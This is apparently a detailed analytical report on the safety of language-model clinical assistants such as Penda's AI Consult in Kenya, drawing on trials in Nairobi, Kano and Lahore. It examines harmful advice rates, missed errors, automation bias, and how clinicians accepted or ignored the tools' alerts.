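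Many of these errors are easy for a clinician to spot, and a list of local abbreviations would prevent some of them. But even if all 50 responses with hallucinations were harmful, another 65 harmful responses contained none, so software that only looked for invented facts would miss more than half of the harmful advice.

### Unsafe red alerts

In the 2025 trial, Agweyu and colleagues asked the expert panel to rate 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The panel rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so and 40 as neutral. It rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate.

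The fall from 7.8% to 4.2% is not evidence that the assistant became safer, because the two figures cover different kinds of output. The 2024 responses ran to several paragraphs, while a red alert contains one concern and one suggested action. By 2025 Penda had added Kenyan guidance to the model's instructions, which may well have helped, but nobody has put the two versions through the same review.

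The rate per alert also differs from the rate per visit. In Penda's earlier 2025 study, between 35% and 45% of visits with the tool began with a red response in at least one category. If each of those visits produced one red alert and 4.2% of alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, about 1.5% to 1.9% of visits would include such an alert, or 15 to 19 a day across Penda at 1,000 visits a day. This is a rough estimate, since some visits produce several red alerts.

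Clinicians' complaints include examples of wrong alerts. One wrote that AI Consult gave a red rating for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Another said it marked treatment as incomplete when the clinician had given a single immediate dose.

Clinicians could also rate each response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated about one response in eight, and 5.5% of those ratings were negative. In the first two weeks, when Penda was still adjusting the instructions, about 13% were negative. The ratings can help a team find irritating or badly timed advice, but a clinician who doesn't recognise harmful advice won't give it a thumbs down.

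### Errors under a green tick

An assistant meant as a safety net also fails when it stays silent about a mistake. The expert panel's review of red alerts could not find such failures, but the physicians who rated Penda's records in early 2025 did not depend on the assistant to tell them where to look. Korom and colleagues compared the errors they found with AI Consult's last response in the same category:

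| Last response in that category | History and examination errors | Test errors | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours track the quality of the history, diagnosis and treatment, so a red or yellow response is a useful warning. But a third of the treatment plans and a fifth of the diagnoses left green contained an error. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so a green tick gave the clinician no useful information about whether the tests were right.

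The widths of the published confidence intervals imply that, for treatment, about 500 of the rated visits ended green, 1,800 yellow and 550 red. On these estimates, about one in nine treatment errors was in a visit left green, and nearly two-thirds were in visits left yellow, a warning that clinicians can ignore. The share in green visits appears higher for diagnosis, at more than a quarter of diagnostic errors.

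These comparisons include visits in shadow mode, so they measure how well the model detected errors, not whether a green tick made clinicians less careful.

The rates also need the same caution as Penda's other error figures, because the physicians often disagreed, which inflates low error rates. If each physician again judged 75% of plans correctly, they would report errors in about 34% of green plans even if only 17% had one. The true error rate for treatment could therefore be half the published one. Even that would be far too high for a clinician to treat a green tick as approval from a senior colleague.

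In three of the seven patient safety reports from Penda clinicians who had AI Consult, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative. A child was wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, a woman in the first three months of pregnancy received a medicine unsafe at that stage, and a clinician missed a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection.

Korom and colleagues classify these cases as harm the assistant failed to prevent, not harm it caused. The physicians who reviewed the 2024 records counted omitted diagnoses and unsuitable medicines as harmful advice, so they might well have classified some of these cases differently. The 7.8% rate and Penda's statement that the tool never actively caused harm can therefore both be correct.

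### What is known about 2026 models

All these figures come from 2024 models, and current models are much more capable. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a harm rate for a 2026 model in an African clinic. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, notes that models now match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, mostly in simulated cases, and that this does not show that they are safe in patient care.

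*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on harm. The researchers built a standard test from 100 questions that American primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions on a nine-point scale. A model made a severe error if it left out an action that all three rated 9 or recommended one that all three rated 1.

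Across 20 language models and four specialised medical tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. (Kenyan physicians also found safety concerns in 37% of Penda's notes, but that figure measures something different.) According to PPC Land, an earlier version of the benchmark covered 31 models, with severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

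The specialised tools, which search medical references before they answer, had the lowest rates. Doximity, which makes such a tool, reports that its tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark.

Neither 2.9% nor 24.6% can be used as a current harm rate at Penda. In one of the published cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested continuing with precautions. Clinical officers in Nairobi mostly see fevers, coughs and diarrhoea, and they lack access to many of the tests and specialists that would earn points in the benchmark.

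The tasks also differ, since the models in the benchmark had to write a complete plan, whereas AI Consult comments on a plan that a clinician has already made. The automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues warn that their percentages are not rates of harm in real care.

Three of their findings are more likely to apply in Kenya. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, which fits what Agweyu and colleagues found when they reviewed the major concerns at Penda. The worst model had more than eight times the severe error rate of the best system, so a clinic's choice of model could matter a great deal. All the models did worse when physicians changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice, which is a concern for clinics where clinicians write notes differently.

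Another study suggests that omitted diagnoses may be hard to eliminate. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports that researchers gave 21 models the details of 29 published cases bit by bit, as a doctor would learn them. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but each failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. By contrast, the Kenyan physicians judged GPT-4o's reasoning about alternatives to be strong in 83% of responses. Marking standards may differ, and GPT-4o also had an easier task at Penda, where it usually started from a clinician's notes and diagnosis.

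Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* covers 20 models, including newer ones. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.8. The top five models were too close to rank reliably. The small Llama 3.1 8B came last with −116.6, worse than a policy of escalating every patient. Scores are points, not percentages, so 73.5 does not mean that 26.5% of the advice was harmful.

Automatic scores can also depend on which model does the judging. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to score medical answers for harm, cites research in which such judges barely agreed on absolute scores, with agreement of 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues' grader agreed with physicians much more closely, at about 0.80 on a similar scale, probably because it only had to check each answer against a list of actions that physicians had already rated.

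A more direct way to get a current rate for Penda would be to run a 2026 model on the same 1,469 visits and have Kenyan physicians judge its advice using the same questions. Agweyu and colleagues have published their ratings and code, but access to the patient records requires approval from an ethics board and Penda's agreement. Running GPT-4o on all the visits cost $7.81, so the main expense would probably be the physicians' time.

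## Whether clinicians reject bad advice

The safety argument for these assistants depends on clinicians rejecting bad advice more often than good advice. A clinician who ignores nearly all of the assistant's advice will also ignore most of its mistakes, but then the patient would be no worse off without the tool. Evidence from Penda, Kano and Lahore suggests that clinicians do filter the advice, though much less reliably than people who make this argument assume.

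### Harmful advice in Penda's final notes

The Kenyan physicians who found harmful advice in 115 of Penda's 2024 visits also checked whether it reached the clinician's final notes. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 visits, partly in 42 and not at all in 48, so at least some of it reached the notes in 58% of the 115 visits. In one published example, the clinician overrode a potentially unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

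When the advice was harmful, clinicians adopted it for 13 of 15 patients aged 40 to 59 and for 54 of 100 younger patients. Perhaps clinicians are less sure of themselves with older patients, who more often have several illnesses. The difference may also be due to chance, since there were so few patients and the comparison between age groups was unplanned.

The assistant also helped clinicians correct their own mistakes. Clinicians changed their notes in 552 visits. According to the full text, the assistant fully removed a risk in the clinician's first notes in 67 of these visits (12.1%) and partly removed one in another 51 (9.2%). The abstract combines the two groups and reports that the assistant "fully mitigated" a risk in 118 visits, but the 12.1% it gives is for the first group alone. Clinicians also adopted harmful advice in 67 visits, but the matching number is a coincidence.

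Per 1,000 visits with the assistant, the two sides compare as follows:

| | Fully | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the clinician's first notes removed | 46 | 80 |
| Harmful advice adopted | 17 | 46 |

The tool did more good than harm by these counts. But the counts include every risk equally, and a single missed emergency could do more harm than many unnecessary antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues don't compare the severity of the risks removed with the severity of the bad advice clinicians adopted.

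Some of these changes might also have happened without the assistant. As Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge, a clinician who asked for advice halfway through a visit may already have decided on a treatment but not yet typed it. The physicians could only compare the notes before and after the advice. They attributed a change to the assistant if it matched something specific in the response and differed from the first notes. By that rule, clinicians introduced a new risk in 13 visits without prompting from the assistant.

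### Why clinicians seemed to prefer harmful advice

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Most of this gap could have a simpler explanation than clinicians being drawn to bad advice. If they were drawn to it, letting them decide whether to follow the tool's advice would make the tool more dangerous.

The 22% is a little uncertain. It seems to be the 118 visits with a reduced risk divided by the 547 in which the first notes raised a safety concern. The paper also reports 362 visits in which clinicians carried on with a risky plan despite helpful guidance. Adding those to the 118 gives 480 visits with useful advice about a risk, and clinicians acted on the advice in 25% of them. The gap between helpful and harmful advice is large with either percentage.

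Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 917 of the 1,469 visits (62%), and this alone could produce such a gap. A clinician who never reads the assistant's answers will leave mistakes in the notes whether the assistant approves or corrects them. If the assistant approved a mistake, a reviewer may record that the clinician adopted harmful advice. If it corrected the mistake, the reviewer will record that the clinician ignored good advice. This clinician would therefore appear to follow all of the harmful approvals and none of the helpful corrections.

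This probably happened often, because the authors' later audit found that most of the 37 major safety concerns were omissions such as these approvals. The audit did not cover the 78 minor concerns. Agweyu and colleagues write in their discussion that all 67 cases of adopted harmful advice came from visits in which clinicians changed their notes. That would weaken the explanation but not rule it out, because a clinician can correct a dose and leave an approved mistake elsewhere in the same notes.

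Researchers could compare the first and last notes from those 67 visits to estimate how often the assistant led clinicians to add a new mistake. The number can't be higher than 67 and may be much lower.

Clinicians may also approve bad advice because it matches what they already believe. A clinician who wrongly believes that a child needs an antibiotic has no reason to question an assistant that agrees. The clinician and the model protect patients best when they make different mistakes, because each can then catch the other's. When they make the same mistake, telling the clinician to be more sceptical of AI is unlikely to help, because the clinician held the mistaken view before seeing the model's advice.

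### Which recommendations health workers in Kano followed

The Kano trial gives a better view of what clinicians do with individual recommendations, because health workers wrote a complete plan before they saw any feedback. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to analyse the feedback in three steps:

1. GPT-5 split the feedback on each patient into separate recommendations and picked out those that called for a change.
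2. It compared each of these with the on-site physician's plan. A recommendation counted as moving towards that plan if it would, for example, add a medicine the physician had also chosen. It counted as moving away if it would add a test or medicine the physician had not chosen. For some recommendations the direction was unclear.
3. In a separate prompt, GPT-5 compared the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback, and marked each recommendation as followed or ignored.

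The feedback recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient, although the model had instructions to be concise. About 53% of these changes would have moved the plan towards the physician's, 35% would have moved it away, and the direction of the other 12% was unclear. Health workers followed 34% of the recommendations. Of the changes they made, 58% moved the plan towards the physician's, which is only slightly better than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

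That average hides large differences between kinds of recommendation. Each percentage below is the published average for followed recommendations divided by the published average for all recommendations.

| Subject of the recommendation | Towards the physician's plan, per 100 patients | Share followed | Away from the physician's plan, per 100 patients | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 49 | 52% | 43 | 35% |
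| Laboratory tests | 37 | 48% | 49 | 45% |
| Care advice | 36 | 34% | 16 | 11% |
| History and examination | 73 | 24% | 22 | 23% |
| All | 198 | 37% | 132 | 34% |

Health workers showed some judgement about prescriptions and care advice, and a rough calculation suggests those two gaps are too large to be due to chance. They showed almost no judgement about tests. The overall gap is small partly because many of the better recommendations concerned the history and examination, and health workers rarely followed those. Following these recommendations may mean questioning or examining the patient again, which takes more effort than changing a prescription.

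For every 100 patients, the health workers made 74 changes towards the physician's plan and 44 away from it, a net gain of 30. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have made 198 changes towards the plan and 132 away, a net gain of 66. By this crude count, they rejected more good advice than bad. The exception was advice about tests, where accepting every recommendation would have produced 12 more changes away from the plan than towards it. The health workers' choices reduced that difference to 4.

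The count is crude because it gives a question about a cough the same weight as a dangerous medicine. It also treats the physician's plan as correct, although these physicians would have missed most of the patients with anaemia. A correct recommendation to test for anaemia could therefore count as moving away from the physician's plan, which weakens the finding that health workers were poor at choosing between recommendations about tests. Abaluck and colleagues report no human check of GPT-5's labels either.

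The trial's conditions could have made the health workers more or less vigilant. The researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only advice they agreed with, which is more preparation than many users would get. But nobody carried out their plans, so bad advice could not hurt anyone and they had less reason to question it. In an ordinary clinic, they might be more careful, or too busy to read the feedback closely.

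### Mistakes noticed but not reported

After each patient, the Kano health workers answered a survey question about whether the model had made an error. They reported an error in 0.5% of visits, or about 3 of 642. When they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered a similar question (56%) agreed that the model's responses had contained errors.

The two results are compatible. Each health worker saw between 25 and 40 patients and needed to notice only one error to agree at the end. But even if each of the ten noticed only one, that is still about three times as many errors as they reported after visits. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that health workers kept quiet because reporting an error meant filling in a mandatory explanation, which a busy person could easily avoid by answering no.

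Penda's clinicians had an easier way to complain, a thumbs-down button, but hardly used it in 2024. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, they rated 31% of the assistant's responses between February and October, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The 7.8% rate of harmful advice comes from part of the same period but covers only the longest type of response, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap this wide suggests that a thumbs up is weak evidence that the advice was safe. A clinician may give one because the answer was quick, clear or reassuring.

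Four of the clinicians interviewed said the assistant had misidentified medicines, and one said it could depart from Kenyan protocols on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes medicines. Clinicians in Nairobi deal with these subjects regularly. The interviews can't show how many mistakes clinicians missed on less familiar ones.

### Planted errors in Lahore

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Lahore that measured how well doctors catch errors in a language model's advice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves so that they would know exactly where they were. They gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with errors inserted in three of the six cases. Three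 physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Even after 20 hours of AI training, doctors given advice with planted errors scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given the flawed advice made the correct first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

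These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the doctors did equally well on the unaltered cases, the effect of the errors on the other three was about twice what the averages show. The doctors' first choice would then have been correct in roughly 60% of cases with bad advice, compared with about 90% with sound advice.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so not every doctor read the bad advice. If those who didn't consult it did as well as the other group, then those who did consult it made the correct diagnosis in only about half of the cases with errors. This estimate is rough, since a doctor may have consulted ChatGPT for some cases and not others. It suggests that doctors often overcame the errors, but not often enough to be a reliable safeguard.

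Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the trial is stronger evidence than either African study that bad advice caused the worse answers, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of such tools have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A doctor working from a written case can't examine the patient or ask another question, and no patient is harmed if the answer is wrong.

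Errors were also much more common than in real use, which could have made the doctors more careful, since finding one obvious mistake may make them suspicious of the rest. A clinician whose assistant has been right all week may hardly read its next answer. On the other hand, the planted errors were clinically significant, while about two-thirds of the harmful responses at Penda raised only minor concerns. The 14 points therefore can't be used to estimate the damage at Penda.

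### Automation bias or missing knowledge

Clinicians can accept bad advice for two reasons that look the same in a patient's record. Some know enough to spot the mistake but don't use that knowledge because they trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias. Others lack the knowledge and would miss the mistake however carefully they read.

An experiment could separate errors caused by wrong advice from errors clinicians would have made anyway. It would give the same cases to two similar groups of clinicians, one with no advice and one with wrong advice. Suppose 80% of the first group diagnose a case correctly, but only 50% of the second group do. The advice then misled about 30% of the second group, while another 20% would have been wrong anyway because they lacked the necessary knowledge or made a mistake of their own. The Lahore trial can't separate these errors because it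 had no group working without AI.

There is evidence that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect support reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain this drop, because the professionals must sometimes have given up a correct judgement they would have reached on their own.

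Experience still strongly affects whether clinicians reject bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

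| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups' accuracy was within three percentage points. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. A clinic that looked only at average results could conclude that the assistant had made its junior staff as good as its senior staff, and discover the difference only when the assistant gave wrong advice.

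Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, so expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. Radiologists reading images also do very different work from clinical officers treating coughs and fevers. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same pattern more widely, with non-specialists and junior trainees agreeing with incorrect AI output more often. This is worrying for clinics where every user is a generalist with three years of training.

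The two problems need different remedies. To reduce automation bias, a clinic can try to get clinicians to use what they already know, for example by asking them to write down their own plan before they see the advice. Health workers in Kano did this and still adopted 15 prescription changes per 100 patients that moved their plans away from the physician's. Some of these changes may have replaced a good choice, and others may have added an unnecessary medicine to a plan that was already poor. Counting the two kinds separately would give a better idea of how much of the problem was automation bias.

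Asking clinicians to think harder won't help if they lack the knowledge to recognize bad advice. They need something other than the assistant to check the advice against, such as a dosing table, a laboratory test or a colleague. The same review found that people defer to AI more when its output is difficult to verify, so an easy way to check a dose might also reduce automation bias. The AI's own explanations are less promising because they don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

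AI Consult may even have removed one of these checks. Thirteen of the Penda staff interviewed in 2024 said that it had reduced the time they spent seeking second opinions from colleagues. One said they no longer had to go from room to room to find someone. The model will often know more than a colleague, but a colleague can look at the patient and is less likely to make the same mistake as the model. The interviewers did not study whether clinicians were becoming dependent on the assistant, and noted that there is little research on what happens to care when such a tool is withdrawn.

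### A traffic light on the model's advice

In the Lahore researchers' follow-up trial, Qazi and colleagues tried to direct doctors' attention to doubtful advice. They randomised 72 doctors with AI training to work through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other group first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. For each case, this group also saw an accuracy score and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

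The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The planted errors in the first trial had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of the loss. That comparison is loose because the two trials used different models and the confidence interval ranges from a small fraction of the loss to almost all of it. Some of the gain may also have come from green lights encouraging doctors to accept good advice they would otherwise have doubted.

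Qazi and colleagues describe the cues as a nudge that helps doctors match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. A red light also shows the doctor that other models rated the advice as wrong, which is useful even to someone who could never have found the error alone. The trial therefore can't establish whether the doctors used their own knowledge better or simply deferred to the other models. Deferring might be just as valuable for a health worker with no senior colleague, as long as the light is usually right.

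Its reliability in a clinic is unknown. ChatGPT did not make the errors planted in the advice, and other models may find planted errors fairly easy to spot. They could be worse at catching ChatGPT's own mistakes, because models trained on similar text may share the same gaps. A wrong green light could then make clinicians more confident in bad advice. Wrong green lights have already occurred at Penda, where a third of the treatment plans that AI Consult left green contained an error. A fairer test would give clinical officers, instead of doctors, real model mistakes such as the 115 harmful responses from Penda.

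## Whether clinicians act on good advice

An assistant also fails when clinicians don't act on its correct advice, and this seems to have been the more common failure at Penda. In the review of 2024 records, clinicians continued with a risky plan despite helpful guidance in 362 visits, and adopted harmful advice in 67. Penda later got clinicians to respond to many more alerts, partly by ranking them on how often they responded. But clinicians who are praised for following the model's advice may become less willing to overrule it.

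### Asking for help only with hard cases

Korom and colleagues put use of version 1 at 60%, which looks more like a late peak than an average. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* covers 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024. Clinicians used the assistant in 22% of those visits overall, and the share rose from 4% to 47% over the eight months. Local managers and habits probably mattered, because use also differed widely between clinics with the same software. Agweyu and colleagues report that in September clinicians used it in 81% of consultations at Kangemi and 41% at Umoja 2.

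The interviews with 42 staff help explain the slow start. Seven said they had at first been sceptical or afraid that the assistant would replace them, and that training and support from colleagues had changed their minds. Eighteen relied on it for a range of tasks, but six kept it for complex or unclear cases, and ten used it only occasionally, often to confirm a decision. One compared it to a calculator, which is slower than mental arithmetic for adding one and one.

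Asking for advice only on hard cases is a sensible way to save time if clinicians can tell which cases are hard, but a clinician who is confidently wrong won't ask. Agweyu and colleagues point to a similar problem in a Google study with simulated patients. Primary care physicians in that study were more confident in their plans than less extensively trained clinicians who had help from an AI system, but the physicians did no better.

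Other reasons for not following the advice were practical. Staff complained that a poor internet connection delayed the answers and that the assistant sometimes suggested medicines they couldn't get in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues think such failures made clinicians trust the tool less and then ignore good advice as well.

### Red alerts that changed little

Version 2 ran in every visit. At the start of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits were left in red, the most severe warning level, both when clinicians saw the tool's warnings and when it ran in shadow mode, with the warnings hidden. In this period, showing clinicians the most severe warnings had almost no effect on whether they fixed the problem.

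Some clinicians probably did not see the alerts in time. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and red alerts did not appear reliably. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, so a warning about a medicine could arrive after the patient had gone to collect it. OpenAI adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were.

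In one of these early visits, an infant had vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation. AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. The infant died. Penda had not yet begun tracking whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate also died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The software had logged several red alerts for that patient but did not display them. Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable.

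### Coaching, champions and a ranking

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and decided that the main problem was how clinicians responded. From March 2025 they ran a campaign to change this:

- In regular training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care.
- A high-performing clinician at each clinic became a "peer champion", who showed others how to use the tool and gave them feedback every week.
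- Managers told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers it put them in. Many were surprised by their position.
- Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Korom and colleagues do not mention any payment.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Most clinicians improved, and the best tenth went from leaving about 20% of visits in red to almost none. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that they were generally disengaged, but some may have had good reasons to disagree with the model. Physicians could check this by reading the alerts these clinicians refused and judging how often they were right to refuse them.

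The benefit in the physicians' ratings also grew, except for tests:

| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors, first month (95% confidence interval) | Relative fall in errors, during the campaign (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
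| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues call the later effect "significantly greater", but that claim is too strong for treatment. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that if the tool's effect on treatment had stayed the same, chance would produce a change at least this large about 7% of the time. The evidence that the effect grew is a little stronger for history and examination, and weaker for diagnosis.

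Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the campaign's coaching and ranking, because during the first month Penda's engineers made the tool faster and more reliable and adjusted its thresholds, and clinicians got used to it. Starting the campaign in half of the clinics a month before the others would have separated its effect from that of the other changes. Another clinic network could do this when it introduces a similar tool.

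### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The later trial added no incentives to use AI Consult. In its sample of 1,000 red alerts, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The expert panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified, even though it considered most of the advice sound.

It would be easy to conclude that clinicians wrongly ignored the assistant seven times out of ten. The detailed counts in the paper's flow diagram don't support that:

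| Panel's view of the alert | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 (26%) | 234 (47%) | 130 (26%) |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 (12%) | 298 (70%) | 76 (18%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate, somewhat or clearly | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians completely ignored 206 of the 918 alerts that gave sound advice, or 22%. In most of the decisions the panel called unjustified (487 of 716), the clinician had followed part of the advice. The panel judged only 86 of the 573 partial responses and 18 of the 232 refusals to be justified.

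The panel therefore seems to have expected full compliance with nearly every sound alert. It approved 180 of the decisions to follow an alert fully, the same as the number of sound alerts that clinicians fully followed. That standard may be too strict. A clinician who stops an unnecessary antibiotic but skips a suggested test because the patient can't afford it has followed the more important part of the advice. Clinicians who refused advice may also have had good reasons that they didn't write down, so the panel couldn't consider them.

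In the same counts, clinicians refused 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate alerts outright, compared with 22% of the sound ones, which is somewhat reassuring. Only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so the 40% is imprecise, but the difference is probably not due to chance. These results look better than those from 2024, but the two aren't directly comparable, because following a red alert usually means changing something, not just leaving an approved mistake in place.

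Agweyu and colleagues do not report a left-in-red rate for the trial, so it is unclear whether the gains from Penda's campaign lasted after Penda's own study ended. Visits with the tool took longer in that study, mainly when the clinician had a lot of feedback to deal with, but they did not take longer in the trial. Clinicians may have become quicker at handling alerts, or they may have engaged with them less without coaching.

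### The risk in ranking clinicians on alerts

A clinician can clear a red alert by correcting a mistake, but also by rewording the notes until the model stops flagging them or by accepting wrong advice. All three lower the left-in-red rate. A clinician who correctly refuses a bad alert gets a worse rate and may drop in the ranking.

The outside physicians found no error in 32% of the treatment plans left in red, or in 54% of the diagnoses. Those figures are rough because the physicians often disagreed with each other, but they suggest that a clinician who clears every alert sometimes changes a decision that was fine. The ideal rate of alerts left in red is therefore above zero. It would be worth finding out how the best-ranked clinicians got their rates close to zero.

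Clinicians may have come to write notes that suit language models in particular. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits using the physicians' instructions. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 13% in the physicians', while history errors fell by 46% and 32%, respectively. They suggest one possible reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians who learn to meet AI Consult's criteria may also get better ratings from similar models. But disagreement among the physicians would also shrink the effect they measured, so the gap doesn't prove that clinicians were writing for the software.

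Penda still has a good case for the campaign. Its managers checked the quality of the alerts before pushing clinicians to act on them, and the peer champions were supposed to explain the tool's limitations as well as its strengths. Managers also used the left-in-red rate to find out what was going wrong, since a high rate could mean that a clinician wasn't seeing the alerts, wasn't reading them or disagreed with them. Errors also fell, as judged by physicians who knew nothing about the tool.

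The trial's counts also support Penda. Of the 1,000 red alerts, clinicians ignored 206 that were sound and refused 17 that were unsafe or inappropriate. If they had fully followed every alert, they would have acted on about 12 more sound alerts for each additional unsafe or inappropriate one, not counting the alerts they partly followed. When most warnings are right and clinicians ignore many of them, encouraging clinicians to respond will probably help patients on average.

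The panel did not compare the severity of these cases, so one of the 17 refusals might have prevented more harm than dozens of the missed improvements would have. The ratio also depends on the model staying this accurate. If an update made it less accurate, clinicians used to clearing alerts would be less likely to resist the bad ones or report them.

Penda could test this worry using its existing records. Physicians would judge whether red alerts were sound, using one sample from the first month and another from the end of the campaign, without knowing the dates. Researchers would then compare how often clinicians followed the sound and unsound alerts in each period. If clinicians followed more of the sound alerts but no more of the unsound ones, the campaign improved their judgement. If they followed more of both, it mainly taught them to comply.

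This would require reading many alerts, because few are unsound. Suppose clinicians followed 60% of unsound alerts at least partly before the campaign and 80% after it. Researchers would need about 80 unsound alerts from each period to have a good chance of detecting that change, according to the standard sample-size formula. If about 4% of alerts are unsound, as in the trial, physicians would have to read roughly 2,000 alerts per period to find that many. Penda could also change what it rewards by ranking clinicians on a smaller sample of reviewed alerts and giving them credit for rejecting unsound ones.

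### Fewer alerts to begin with

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits that "started red", meaning that the model's first response in at least one category was red, fell from 45% to 35% over the study. It stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians without the tool, so changes to the model's instructions can't explain the fall. By the end, the two groups differed by 20 percentage points in visits left in red and by 10 to 15 points in visits that started red. So about half of the improvement in visits left in red came from fewer visits starting red.

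OpenAI concludes that clinicians had learned to avoid common pitfalls. An alert about the patient's history could also lead to a better diagnosis later in the same visit, without the clinician learning anything lasting. But Korom and colleagues found a similar decline when they looked only at history alerts, which come early in the visit, so this effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Clinicians' own accounts are consistent with their having learned from the tool. Eight of the staff interviewed about version 1 said it had been useful for learning. In the survey at the end of the 2025 study, clinicians called version 2 "a learning tool" and said it had made them think harder about prescribing unnecessary medicines. All 36 who answered said it improved the care they gave, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. But 21 of the 57 clinicians with the tool didn't answer, and clinicians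 who ignored the tool may have been less likely to respond. Some comments were more guarded. One clinician wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead", and another wrote that it kept changing its approach to the patient's management.

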